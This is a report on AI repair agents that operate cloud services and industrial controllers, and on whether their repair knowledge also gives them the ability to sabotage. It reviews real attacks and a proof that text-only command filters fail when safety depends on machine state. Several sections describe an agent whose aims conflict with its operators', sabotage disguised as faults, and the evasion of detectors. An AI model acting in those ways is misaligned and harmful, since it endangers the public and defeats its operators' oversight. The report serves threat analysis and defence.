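# Repair knowledge and sabotage capability in AI agents that operate critical infrastructure

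## How infrastructure is operated and repaired, and what AI agents do there

Critical infrastructure consists of systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals and communications. Much of it depends on online services that run in data centres and on industrial controllers that run physical equipment. Both break down, so people monitor them for faults and make repairs. Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model reads information about a system, chooses an action, receives the result and continues until it reaches a goal.

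A repair agent is an AI system that can inspect a live service or plant, find a fault, and propose or carry out a fix. The agent needs to know how the service or plant normally behaves and how it fails, and it often needs permission to make changes. A saboteur would want the same knowledge and permission, so an agent good enough to repair infrastructure might also be able to damage it in ways that nobody would recognise as deliberate.

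### One incident in a software service

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is software companies' term for the work of keeping large services running. Engineers take turns on call, and when something breaks they follow a fairly standard sequence of steps.

One kind of failure that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes to its customers begins when a team releases new code that uses a database inefficiently. The database reaches its limit and starts rejecting requests, and users notice that the service has become slow. Monitoring software alerts the engineer on call, who at Google typically has five minutes to acknowledge the alert, according to Google Cloud. The engineer then judges how serious the problem is. *Effective Troubleshooting*, Google's guide for engineers who do this work, advises them to get the service running as well as it can before acting on the natural urge to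 look for the cause. That may mean sending traffic elsewhere, dropping some of it or switching off a subsystem. In the database example, the engineer would probably roll back the release, which means restoring the previous version of the code.

Diagnosis comes next and starts with telemetry, the data an operator uses to judge a system's condition. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, sort this data into metrics (measurements such as processor use), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through many services). The engineer combines telemetry with knowledge of how the system works and how it tends to fail, and draws up a short list of possible causes. To test them, the engineer can check each one against the telemetry, or change the live system in a controlled way and watch what happens. Such changes have side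 effects. Google gives the example of an engineer who turns on detailed logging to study a slow service and makes it slower.

Engineers investigating an incident have good reason to suspect a recent change, but the cause is sometimes something else. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents at one large cloud service. In a case from Google's own platform, a customer reported that an application had slowed sharply. Response times had risen nearly tenfold, and processor time had nearly quadrupled. The engineers ruled out a surge in traffic because the only spike they could see was brief, while the slowdown went on for days. They also ruled out a new release, because the trouble began on a Saturday, days after the last one. Other applications on the same infrastructure ran normally.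 The first lead came when a developer noticed that one other measurement had climbed at the same time.

After a repair, someone has to verify that it worked. Tian and colleagues, who built a test environment for repair agents, count a fault as repaired only if the symptoms go away and don't return, or if they can confirm that the faulty part itself was corrected. Proving what caused the fault is harder. Google's engineers often cannot reproduce a failure in a live system, and several factors may have combined to cause it, so they identify only probable causes and write a postmortem, a record of what went wrong and how to prevent a repeat. A service can therefore be restored without anyone being certain why it failed, so a deliberate act could sometimes pass as a fault.

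### The control loop in a plant

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. An industrial control system (ICS) is a type of OT that combines the controllers, sensors, operator screens and networks that run a particular process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop at the centre of an ICS.

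In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) compares it with a target called the set point. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sends commands to equipment. If the level is too low, the PLC starts a pump. The sensor then measures the level again, and the loop continues without human intervention. Loops like this repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

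People interact with the control loop from two places. Operators use a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the state of the process and lets them change set points and other parameters. Engineers use an engineering workstation to write the PLC's program and load it onto the device. An operator's mistake at the HMI might overfill a tank once, but a mistake in the program stays there until somebody finds it.

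Other equipment limits what either of them can do. An interlock is a rule or device that blocks an action when the machine state (the current condition of the equipment) makes it unsafe. For example, an interlock can keep a press from closing while its guard is open. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, this system brings the process to a safe state. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that a failure in the controls could not disable the protection. Some modern designs let the two communicate, and some put both in a single device.

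Repairs are harder to schedule and undo in a plant than in the cloud. Restarting a web server interrupts service for a few seconds, but NIST warns that rebooting a component is usually not acceptable in operational technology (OT), because many processes run continuously and operators must plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Equipment often stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary IT. Commands in a plant also move physical equipment, so a wrong one can burst a pipe, and restoring the old code won't repair it.

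### What repair agents do in the cloud

Automated repair is older than language models, but Zhang and colleagues found that earlier machine-learning systems mostly only sorted incidents or recommended solutions. Cloud companies now sell agents that also carry out the fix.

Microsoft made its Azure SRE Agent generally available in March 2026. By its own count, the company had more than 1,300 of these agents working on its own services, and they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. Customers choose how much freedom to give the agent. In review mode, a person approves each action it proposes. In autonomous mode, Microsoft says, it carries out types of action that the customer has approved in advance. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent*, it can manage every Azure service, including virtual machines, databases, storage and network security settings, and it remembers past investigations.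 The agent has since gained its own account identity and can investigate faults on rival clouds, as Microsoft's *azure sre agent* news page reports.

AWS offers a similar product, the AWS Ops Agent (until recently the DevOps Agent). It maps a customer's applications and the connections between them, links alarms that have a common cause, and tests possible explanations against telemetry, code and release history. When it proposes a fix, it names the exact operation, the target and the steps to undo it, and nothing runs until a person approves. It then checks that the problem is gone. Engineers had already been connecting AI coding tools to their logs to do this work, but AWS argues that such tools lack the wider context and operational controls that a large live system needs (InfoQ, 2026).

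Google builds agents for its own engineers. Google's *AI in SRE* describes AI Operator, which reasons about an incident, and Actus, which carries out the actions. Both have safety limits, and nightly tests check whether an agent is ready. A program called AI Insights continuously reviews known incidents and makes what it extracts available to the agents (Google Cloud, *AI in SRE*). Public demonstrations tend to be tidier than real outages. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows a simulated incident from first alert to postmortem, with a human in charge throughout.

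Researchers also study repair agents by deliberately creating faults in test environments. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues put an agent in charge of a running application of 11 to 41 small services while about sixty faults, many of them overlapping, occurred over an hour. The agent had 19 tools, some for reading alerts, logs and source code, and others for restarting a service, changing its configuration, rewriting and redeploying its code, or rolling back a release. Agents often located the faults but seldom finished a repair in time.

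### What agents do around industrial controllers

In industry, most of the products on sale help engineers write control programs. Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026, after a pilot with over 100 companies. The agent works inside Siemens's engineering software, where it writes PLC code, draws operator screens and configures devices. It checks its own output before an engineer reviews it. According to Siemens, a June update lets it read electrical design files and build a complete control project from a plain-language description of a machine. CODESYS, whose programming software many controller makers use, takes a more open approach. Its *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* describes a server that gives outside language models structured access to PLC projects. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The AWS and Microsoft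 agents also support MCP.

Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controllers, sells an assistant for machines that are already running. According to Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*, it monitors process values and log files, forms hypotheses about a fault and gives service staff step-by-step instructions. Beckhoff's *AI for the entire automation process* says the product can also issue "direct system commands", but that specialists approve every result before anything runs. This makes it more similar to the cloud agents than a programming assistant is.

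Research prototypes go further, usually on small equipment. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built an assistant for a demonstration machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The agent has four levels of access: it can give advice, write code, have the code compiled to check for errors, or load it onto the PLC. The engineer must start each step beyond advice. The researchers gave the agent the list of signals, the labels and the existing programs, but they also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, what each sensor detected and which way the conveyor ran, because the files did not contain this information.

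Other researchers let an agent operate the machine directly through OPC UA, a communication standard that lets outside software read a controller's data and call its functions. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) uses OPC UA to offer machine functions to agents as ready-made "skills", which hide how the machine performs them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses it to connect PLCs to higher-level software, in a system that also includes a digital twin, a running computer model of the plant.

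Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test of a spoken or typed interface in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*. They connected five language models in turn to a real Siemens PLC with four adjustable parameters. Each model had three tools: one to read a value, one to set it, and one to raise or lower it by an amount. The models carried out between 90% and 98% of the 50 commands correctly. The most common error was dropping a minus sign. For example, GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. The scoring also counted one request for confirmation as a failure, though asking might have been the best response on a real machine. The team then applied the method to an industrial spray-coating machine, where a small, locally run model could change the speed or start a cleaning sequence on a spoken order.

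Fault recovery by AI agents is still experimental. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) represent a plant as a finite state machine, a map of the conditions it can be in and the permitted moves between them. After a fault, one agent proposes a route back to normal operation. A simulation tries each move, a validator rejects any that breaks a limit, and the agent tries again using the reason for the rejection. If it runs out of attempts, a cautious fallback program or a human takes over. On 180 randomly generated maps, two OpenAI models always found a valid route within five retries. These maps don't model physical quantities such as pressure or heat, so the researchers separately tested the method on a small laboratory heater, where it held the temperature about as well as a conventional controller.

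### Subtle sabotage and where it could come from

Subtle sabotage is deliberate damage or degradation made to look like a fault, an error or ordinary maintenance. It differs from an accident, which is unintended, like the lost minus sign in the Siemens test. It also differs from open disruption, such as a deliberate blackout that the attacker does not try to disguise.

The three can leave similar traces. If a motor speeds up after an order to slow it down, the controller's record shows a new value and perhaps the name of the account that wrote it, but it may not show whether the change was accidental or deliberate. NIST's list of possible incidents in OT includes false information sent to operators to disguise unauthorised changes, so the readings may also have been falsified. Investigators have to infer intent from other evidence, such as a pattern across several events, or saved instructions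 and reasoning.

The intent to cause harm through a repair agent could come from someone else. An outsider might ask the agent for help, take over an account that can give it orders, or plant misleading text or false readings where the agent will find them. The agent would then cause harm while following its instructions or trying to fix a fault that does not exist. The intent could also be the agent's own, if its training gave it aims that conflict with its operators' aims. NIST lists the human counterparts of these two cases, malicious intruders and malicious insiders, and treats human error as a separate threat.

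Assessing each danger requires different evidence. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does it unprompted. An outsider could still cause harm with an agent that never misbehaves on its own, so that danger depends on the agent's capability and how easily people can misuse or fool it. An agent that acts against its operators needs both capability and propensity, and telling an agent to cause damage in a test measures only its capability. Some defences also work against one danger but do little against the other. For example, a strong login keeps intruders out but does little to stop a repair agent that already has access.

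### Three readings of the question

Whether repair ability brings sabotage ability can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

Whether an AI agent can learn to repair equipment without learning to sabotage it may depend on which facts each task requires. To repair a cooling pump, an engineer has to know at what temperature it overheats, what depends on it and which alarm should sound. A saboteur would look up the same things. If most of the useful facts serve both purposes, a developer cannot easily withhold the dangerous ones and still have an agent that repairs competently.

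The question may also be about skills. Someone can understand exactly why pumps fail and still be unable to get past a working plant's interlocks and make a particular pump fail without raising suspicion. A saboteur also has to plan for the investigation afterwards, unlike a repairer, who works in the open and benefits from clear evidence. Only tests of what agents can do will show how far practice at one task carries over to the other.

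The question may instead be whether a particular agent, with the permissions it has in a particular place, could do damage that its operators would not detect. The answer depends as much on how the agent is deployed as on the model. An agent that can only read telemetry may have thorough knowledge of a plant but no means of opening a valve, though it could still give a technician bad advice. The answer can differ between two customers using the same Azure agent if one approves every action and the other has switched on autonomous mode.

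## What knowledge repair and sabotage share

Most of what an engineer knows about the refrigeration system in a food warehouse would also help a saboteur make the freezers fail.

| Kind of knowledge | What a repairer does with it | Does a saboteur need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | Tells a real fault from the brief warming during a defrost | Yes, if staff are to take the damage for ordinary variation |
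| Ways of failing | Draws up a list of likely causes | Yes, though one may be enough |
| Causal links | Traces a warm room back to a valve, a sensor or a setting | Yes, to predict what a change will do |
| Alarms and protective limits | Checks whether the equipment's protection worked | Yes, unless a quick and obvious failure will do |
| Recovery steps | Restarts the equipment in a safe order | Rarely, except to judge how long the damage will last |

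A repairer uses this knowledge to work back from a symptom to its cause, and can open up the broken part, ask a colleague, or try a small change and watch the result. A saboteur has to use it to predict how the plant, its protective equipment and its staff will respond to a change, usually without a rehearsal. This kind of prediction is harder than diagnosis, so a good repairer would not automatically be good at it.

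However, a repairer needs much wider knowledge than a saboteur. An engineer on call has to handle whatever fault occurs, while a saboteur can choose a single weakness. Someone who can fix most of a plant's faults therefore knows many ways to harm it. Similarly, a cloud engineer who learns which database limit brings down a service also learns how to cause that outage.

### What a saboteur needs besides knowledge

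Sabotage requires more than repair knowledge, most obviously a harmful goal. Maintenance engineers in every industry could wreck the equipment they look after, but hardly any of them try.

A saboteur also needs access. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary and Cebul (2020) explain that outsiders usually have to break in twice, first into a company's office network and then into the industrial system behind it. They need both hacking skill and industrial engineering knowledge, and few people have both. Maintenance staff don't need the hacking skill, because their employer has already given them access.

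Protective equipment is the next obstacle, and some of it can't be reached by any software. Cary and Cebul give the example of a pressure relief valve with no network connection, which limits the damage an intruder can do to a pipeline whatever commands the controllers receive. Even networked protection has defeated capable attackers. In 2017 intruders tried to take over the safety controllers at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but a mistake in their malware made the safety system shut the plant down for a short time, with no lasting damage.

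Subtle sabotage also requires concealment, which is harder in a plant than in an office network because an intruder can delete logs but not a crack in a pipe. Unless the damage is immediate, the attacker has to keep the operators from responding while it builds up, which also requires knowing what they can see and what they expect to see. Control theorists have shown that a detector relying on the same model and measurements cannot distinguish some manipulations from normal operation.

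A repair agent starts with some of what sabotage requires. Its operator gives it access, and staff expect it to change things, so its changes do not stand out as an intruder's would. But it has no harmful goal by default, and it may have no way to bypass protection that is physically separate from the controls.

### Process comprehension

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017) for the knowledge that someone needs to attack a plant. They define it as an understanding of the "system characteristics and components responsible for the safe delivery of service", such as water treatment, including every relevant physical and computational attribute. The definition doesn't refer to attack, and a plant's own engineers need to understand the same things.

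Green and colleagues wanted to settle whether industrial control systems are easy targets or nearly impossible to attack, and they found truth in both views. Most industrial devices and protocols lack basic security mechanisms, so even an unskilled intruder may manage to disrupt one. But causing a particular harm to a physical process, without anyone noticing in time, requires the attacker to work out what the system is, how it fails, and which components or variables to change. An intruder who can't do this is unlikely to achieve more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

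They gave several reasons why few attackers could answer these questions. People mostly acquire this knowledge through hands-on work in real facilities, and little of it is public. Manufacturers use proprietary designs, and few tools for collecting information from them were openly available. Inside a plant, the information is scattered, and no single device holds all of it. Every sensor reading and controllable function has an identifier, which engineers call a point, and a point may or may not also have a readable name such as "Valve 1". Matching points to equipment is among the slowest parts of the job.

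An attacker's knowledge of one site also transfers poorly to the next. Two water treatment works may differ in scale, equipment, age and settings, so Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker could reuse techniques but would have to build up process comprehension again at each facility. Cary and Cebul say the same of factories, since a company can make an identical product at two sites with very different control systems. They report that some past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. Gathering information also risks detection. In 2014, malware that collects information about industrial networks was reportedly discovered because it accidentally set off an emergency shutdown.

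This is an argument from engineering, supported by a small test installation that the researchers set up themselves. They did not measure how often real attackers fail or why. But the argument separates two kinds of knowledge that matter for AI agents. A language model can learn general knowledge, such as how pumps and compressors work, from textbooks, but it can get knowledge of a particular site only from that site's files, readings and staff. Kersting and Benndorf, for example, had to describe the layout of their disc-sorting machine to the assistant.

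A company that deploys a repair agent gives it the project files, the names of the points, the alarm history and a map of what depends on what, because the agent works better with them. Green and colleagues, however, recommended that plants classify such information, keep it in as few places as possible, and restrict who can see it, above all the mapping from points to physical equipment. They were also concerned about OPC, a family of standards for connecting software to industrial devices, because an intruder with an OPC connection doesn't have to reconstruct that mapping. Several of the experimental agents that operate machines connect through OPC UA, the current version, which saves them the same work.

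### Attackers who understood the equipment, and some who did not

Public cases allow a rough test of whether understanding the industrial process is what separates damaging attacks from failed ones. Two of the most instructive are in *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the security company's industrial team.

In May 2026 a food producer in Israel called in refrigeration engineers because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up. The engineers expected a mechanical failure but found that somebody had reprogrammed the controllers, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, which draws on findings from Profero, the security firm that handled the response. Profero attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a name it believes the Iranian state uses as cover.

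The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed only settings, including the limits that trigger protection and alarms. Kaspersky ICS CERT notes that the food would have spoiled if the staff had missed those changes. Engineers fixed the older system the same night. On the newer system, the attacker erased the controller's configuration and changed how the valves worked, so liquid carbon dioxide got into three compressors and destroyed them. The refrigerant escaped into the air. The company could not get identical replacements for the compressors, so engineers spent most of a week redesigning much of the system.

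No malware ran on the controllers. According to Cooling Post, the attacker needed only the controllers' ordinary settings and "an understanding of thermodynamics". Kaspersky ICS CERT likewise credits the attackers with a considerable understanding of how modern refrigeration systems work and where their safety is weak. The repair required similar knowledge. To rebuild the erased configuration, the engineers traced every wire in the electrical panel, compared it with the drawings, and re-entered which input belonged to which sensor and which output drove which machine.

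The attack was only partly subtle. It looked like a breakdown until the engineers opened the controller, but the attacker had also changed the password to lock them out, which a breakdown would not explain. The changes to the older system were closer to subtle sabotage, and they did less harm because someone noticed them.

The second case in Kaspersky's review is ZionSiphon, malware meant to raise chlorine to dangerous levels at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace, which published the first analysis in April 2026, found that a programming error makes ZionSiphon delete itself before it does anything, but thought a working version could cause significant damage.

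Analysts at Dragos, an industrial security company, disagreed. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* argues that correcting the error would achieve nothing, because the code behind it is also broken and shows "little to no knowledge" of desalination or industrial protocols. The malware looks for programs and files that do not exist in real plants, and Dragos thinks a language model probably made up the names. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* reaches a similar view of the file names, for which its analysts could find no real-world references. Dragos estimates that the developers would need months of research into water treatment and their target plant to make the malware work, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

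The two attacks differed in access and effort as well as in knowledge, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these factors. The attacker at the food plant had remote access software on the company's networks, while nobody has shown that ZionSiphon's developers ever got into a water plant. Kaspersky's researchers also suspect that the version of ZionSiphon they saw was an unfinished draft. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* therefore goes too far in concluding from these cases that "domain knowledge is the whole distance between those outcomes". Site knowledge also depends partly on access, since an attacker who has been inside a plant can learn how it is arranged.

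Fast16, a much older piece of malware, shows what saboteurs can do when they understand a process well. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne discovered it in 2026 while searching old malware collections. Its main components date from 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Fast16 spread through Windows networks and altered the results of software that engineers used to simulate crashes, structures and water flow, without touching machinery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* quotes SentinelOne's researchers, who describe "small but systematic errors" that could slow a research programme or gradually degrade whatever the engineers were building.

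A later analysis by Symantec, another security company, found that fast16 interfered only with the kind of simulations a nuclear weapons designer would run. An engineer would have received a plausible but wrong answer, with no sign of tampering. Kaspersky ICS CERT infers from the malware's successive versions that somebody used it in practice, though there is no public evidence of what it achieved. Of these cases, fast16 best fits the definition of subtle sabotage. Its developers had to understand the victims' work about as well as the victims did.

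### Using the maintainer's own tools

Attackers can also use engineers' own maintenance tools. The FBI and six other US agencies described such a campaign in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March 2026, a group that the agencies link to Iran has been connecting to controllers left reachable from the internet in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's summary of the advisory, the group connected with legitimate configuration software, including the program that Rockwell Automation supplies to engineers for setting up its controllers.

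The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files and manipulated the data on operators' screens. A project file contains a controller's program and often its engineers' labels and comments, so it is a good source of the site knowledge that Green and colleagues considered scarce. In July the agencies added guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of controller code. They also advise owners of Rockwell controllers to set the physical switch to "run", which blocks remote changes to the program, including those an engineer or a repair agent might want to make.

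Configuration software lets its user change a controller but does not show how the plant will respond. A person who has the software and also knows how the plant will respond is more dangerous. One example is a man who had worked for the contractor that installed a radio-controlled sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia. After the district council rejected his job application, he repeatedly sent radio commands to the pumping stations over about two months in 2000, and hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. Staff at first blamed faults in the new installation. A court convicted him in 2001.

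The Maroochy Shire attack is the closest human parallel to a repair agent that turns against its operators. The attacker did not need months of reconnaissance because he had learned the system by helping to install it, and he sent the kinds of commands that the equipment was built to carry out. His knowledge did not keep the sabotage hidden, however. The faults were so frequent that investigators began to monitor the radio traffic, and they concluded that a person was causing them.

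### Destruction without process knowledge

These cases support the claim that damaging a plant in a controlled way takes an engineer's understanding, but there are only a handful of them, and people selected them because they are striking. Kaspersky's review covers roughly forty incidents by Help Net Security's count, and few of them reached any machinery. Other attackers have done serious harm while knowing little about the process they disrupted. Cary and Cebul point out that an attacker with ransomware or a wiper (malware that destroys data) may need only network access.

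Poland experienced an attack of this sort on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by the national response team CERT Polska, describes how intruders damaged control and communication equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms. At least part of the attack was automated, and it went through each site's devices in order of network address, an order unrelated to what each device does for the plant. The farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but kept generating electricity. On the same day, the intruders tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but the plant's security software stopped them.

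The Polish attack was destructive and obviously not a fault, but the power stayed on. This fits Green and colleagues' prediction that attackers without detailed knowledge will cause only obvious disruption. The intruders may have come close to doing more, though. CERT Polska warns that they had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, although the grid as a whole would have remained stable.

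The 2016 blackout in Kyiv is a harder case for them, because the attack did cut power to part of the city for a few hours. Russian military hackers used malware that Cary and Cebul describe as working around gaps in process comprehension. Some of its parts relied on information from an attack on Ukraine the year before, while others searched the network and guessed the names of devices. The malware also tried to interfere with the grid's protective features, but it failed and left no lasting damage. An attacker can therefore interrupt a power supply by automated guesswork, though the one public example did not defeat the grid's protection.

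An interruption alone can be harmful, whether or not the attackers understand the equipment. In January 2024, attackers disrupted a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv that serves 600 apartment buildings. SecurityWeek reports that residents went without heat in sub-zero temperatures for almost two days.

The counter-argument therefore shows that attackers can do harm without understanding the process. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that subtle sabotage requires such understanding, because the attacks that needed little knowledge were also the ones everybody recognised as attacks. Public records are a poor guide to how common subtle sabotage is, since investigators will have recorded any successful case as an equipment fault, and fast16 went undescribed for about twenty years. Kaspersky ICS CERT asks whether other malware of fast16's quality is still in use, which only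 the organisations that would have made it can answer.

### Whether the knowledge is still scarce

Green and colleagues wrote in 2017, before language models could explain how a refrigeration plant works. In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help the best attackers, who could use it to model a plant and rehearse an attack, but to do little for less capable ones. Kaspersky's researchers, by contrast, now think AI tools will soon close the skill gap between today's clumsy attackers and the experts of the past. Industrial companies increasingly use these tools, including large public models, to work on their control systems, and Kaspersky ICS CERT argues that the tools are accumulating knowledge that attackers will one day exploit.

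Part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because what a plant's engineer types into a public model reaches other users only if the provider trains on it and the model retains it, and Kaspersky offers no example of this happening. A model's general knowledge helps an attacker more immediately. During an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a model identified an industrial gateway that the attacker had not been looking for. But recognising a gateway takes far less knowledge than working out what would destroy the machines behind it.

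The other evidence from 2026 is mixed. If Dragos is right, ZionSiphon's developers asked a model for information about a desalination plant and got made-up details. In August, NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated tools against Siemens controllers in the United States. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes that activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. In these cases AI helped attackers find controllers and communicate with them, abilities that were never scarce. A stronger model would probably make up fewer details, but it could not accurately describe a particular plant's wiring unless somebody gave it that information.

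The operator of a repair agent has to give it the site's own information before it can repair anything there. An outsider who takes over the agent gains a tool that already holds the plant's files and can explain them, and so avoids much of the slow reconnaissance that has exposed earlier intruders. An agent with harmful aims of its own would not need to do any reconnaissance. A developer might try to remove dangerous engineering knowledge from the model, but the operator would still have to supply the site's information.

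## Why the same command can repair or damage

Many of the commands that can do serious damage are ones that engineers need for ordinary maintenance. A repair agent has to know the site it works on, so an operator worried about sabotage might restrict its commands instead of its knowledge. The simplest ways to do this, a list of forbidden commands or a filter that blocks any that look dangerous, could also block that maintenance.

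A routine command brought down Amazon's storage service, S3, in February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer looking into a slow billing system followed an established procedure and ran a command to take a few servers out of service. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers and needed a full restart, and the service took just over four hours to recover.

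AWS kept the command afterwards because removing and replacing servers is part of how it keeps its systems running. It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave part of the system below its minimum capacity. Whether the tool accepts a request now depends on how much capacity the system has at that moment, which can't be determined from the command alone.

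### A proof about commands and machine state

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, build a formal argument on this dependence. They consider an interface that lets an operator, agent or attacker send plain-language commands to a PLC. Their main example is the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", sent to a machine with a light curtain, a safety sensor that detects when something blocks a beam of light. An interlock requires the machine to stand still while anything blocks the beam.

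Suppose the machine is standing still and every safety condition other than the light curtain is met. The correct decision is to allow the command if the curtain is clear and deny it if someone is reaching through. The command is the same in both cases, and only one sensor reading differs.

To state this generally, let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict, "allow" or "deny", on command c in machine state s. Taukoor and colleagues call safety text-identifiable over a set of states S if, for every command c and any two states s₁ and s₂ in S,

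σ(c, s₁) = σ(c, s₂).

This means the correct verdict on a command c is the same in every state s, so it can be written as a function of the command alone, σ(c, s) = g(c). The light curtain is a counterexample, because the correct verdict on the same command depends on the state.

When safety is not text-identifiable, no fixed rule that takes only the command as input can always be right. Some command c must be safe in one state, s₁, and unsafe in another, s₂. Any such rule f gives the same verdict, f(c), in both states, so it is wrong in one of them.

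Allowing or denying the command at random doesn't help. A rule that allows it with probability q is right with probability q when "allow" is correct and with probability 1 − q when "deny" is correct. On average, it gets q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two states right, whatever the value of q. If it chooses independently in each state, it gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter.

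The proof makes no assumption about how f works, so it applies equally to a list of banned words and to a model far more capable than any that exists today. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a related result about safety checks that sometimes make mistakes. For any rate of missed violations that an operator will tolerate, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, and no combination of checks that use the same information can go below it. Past a certain point, making a text-only filter stricter or looser only trades missed damage against blocked repairs.

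Cloud services have commands like this too. Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines, lets an application's owner set a minimum number of copies that must stay available. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of an application with three copies and a minimum of two. Before rebooting a machine, an administrator requests that the copy on it be moved elsewhere. Kubernetes moves it if all three copies are available, but rejects the same kind of request while one is still restarting.

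Some harmful commands can be recognized from their wording. Of the 209 commands in Taukoor and colleagues' wider test set, 35 were requests for a value outside the equipment's permitted range, and 87 were requests to bypass a protection. One small model denied 8 of the 35 out-of-range commands without the permitted ranges and 32 with them. A text filter can therefore catch crude requests, but a saboteur who wants the damage to look like a fault has little reason to send such a request.

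### What language models did with the missing information

The proof shows that a model needs the machine state, but not that a model will use it correctly. To test whether models do, Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases for three systems: a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Each pair has one command and two machine states that require opposite verdicts. In 12 pairs, the states differ in only one value. For example, opening the inlet valve is acceptable when the mixing tank is half full and unacceptable when it is nearly full.

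They gave four small open-weight models 50 cases to judge, 33 unsafe and 17 safe, including the 30 cases from the pairs. The models first saw only the command, then the command with the equipment's rules, and finally the command with the rules and the current machine state. Each model judged every case five times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. A pair counted as correct only if the model allowed the command in the safe state and denied it in the unsafe one. They call this procedure an "answerability audit" because it checks whether the input contains enough information to determine the answer before anyone attributes a mistake to the model.

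| | Correct cases, command only (of 50) | Correct pairs, command only (of 15) | Correct cases with rules and state (of 50) | Correct pairs with rules and state (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33 | 0 | 48 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18 | 1 | 43 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| Always deny | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Always allow | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

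Without the machine state, no model could reliably tell the paired cases apart. Adding the rules alone didn't change this. Qwen got one pair right, and the other models got none. The few correct pairs without state came from models that answered inconsistently when given the same prompt again. With the state, three of the four models improved, and the best got 13 pairs right.

The table also shows that raw accuracy can mislead. Because 33 of the 50 cases are unsafe, denying every command scores 66%. Mistral Small did this when it saw only the commands, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34%. Neither model could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, so the larger model's higher score doesn't show that it is safer. A test with mostly safe cases would have reversed their ranking.

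Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix of cases by averaging the share of unsafe cases a model denies and the share of safe cases it allows. A model that always denies scores 100% on unsafe cases and 0% on safe ones, averaging 50%, the same as one that always allows. The paired score is even stricter. With the full information, Llama got 34 cases right, slightly more than it would have by always denying, but it got no pairs right because it still denied 94% of the cases. A repair agent behind such a filter would be safe mainly because the filter would block almost everything it tried to do.

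Taukoor and colleagues also swapped the two states within each pair, which reverses the correct verdicts. The models then got 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs right, in the order of the table, so the successful ones were responding to the values, not just to the presence of extra text. An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. This confirms only that the inputs were sufficient to determine the verdicts, because the researchers had used the same rules to define the correct answers.

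The scores are weak evidence of how well models in general would do this job. The researchers used only fifteen pairs, and they wrote the commands and all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real controller's program. Much larger models would probably score higher when given the state. The state information was complete, current and clearly labelled, which real telemetry often isn't. Nobody executed the commands, even in a simulation. These limits don't affect the proof, which holds for any model that doesn't receive the state.

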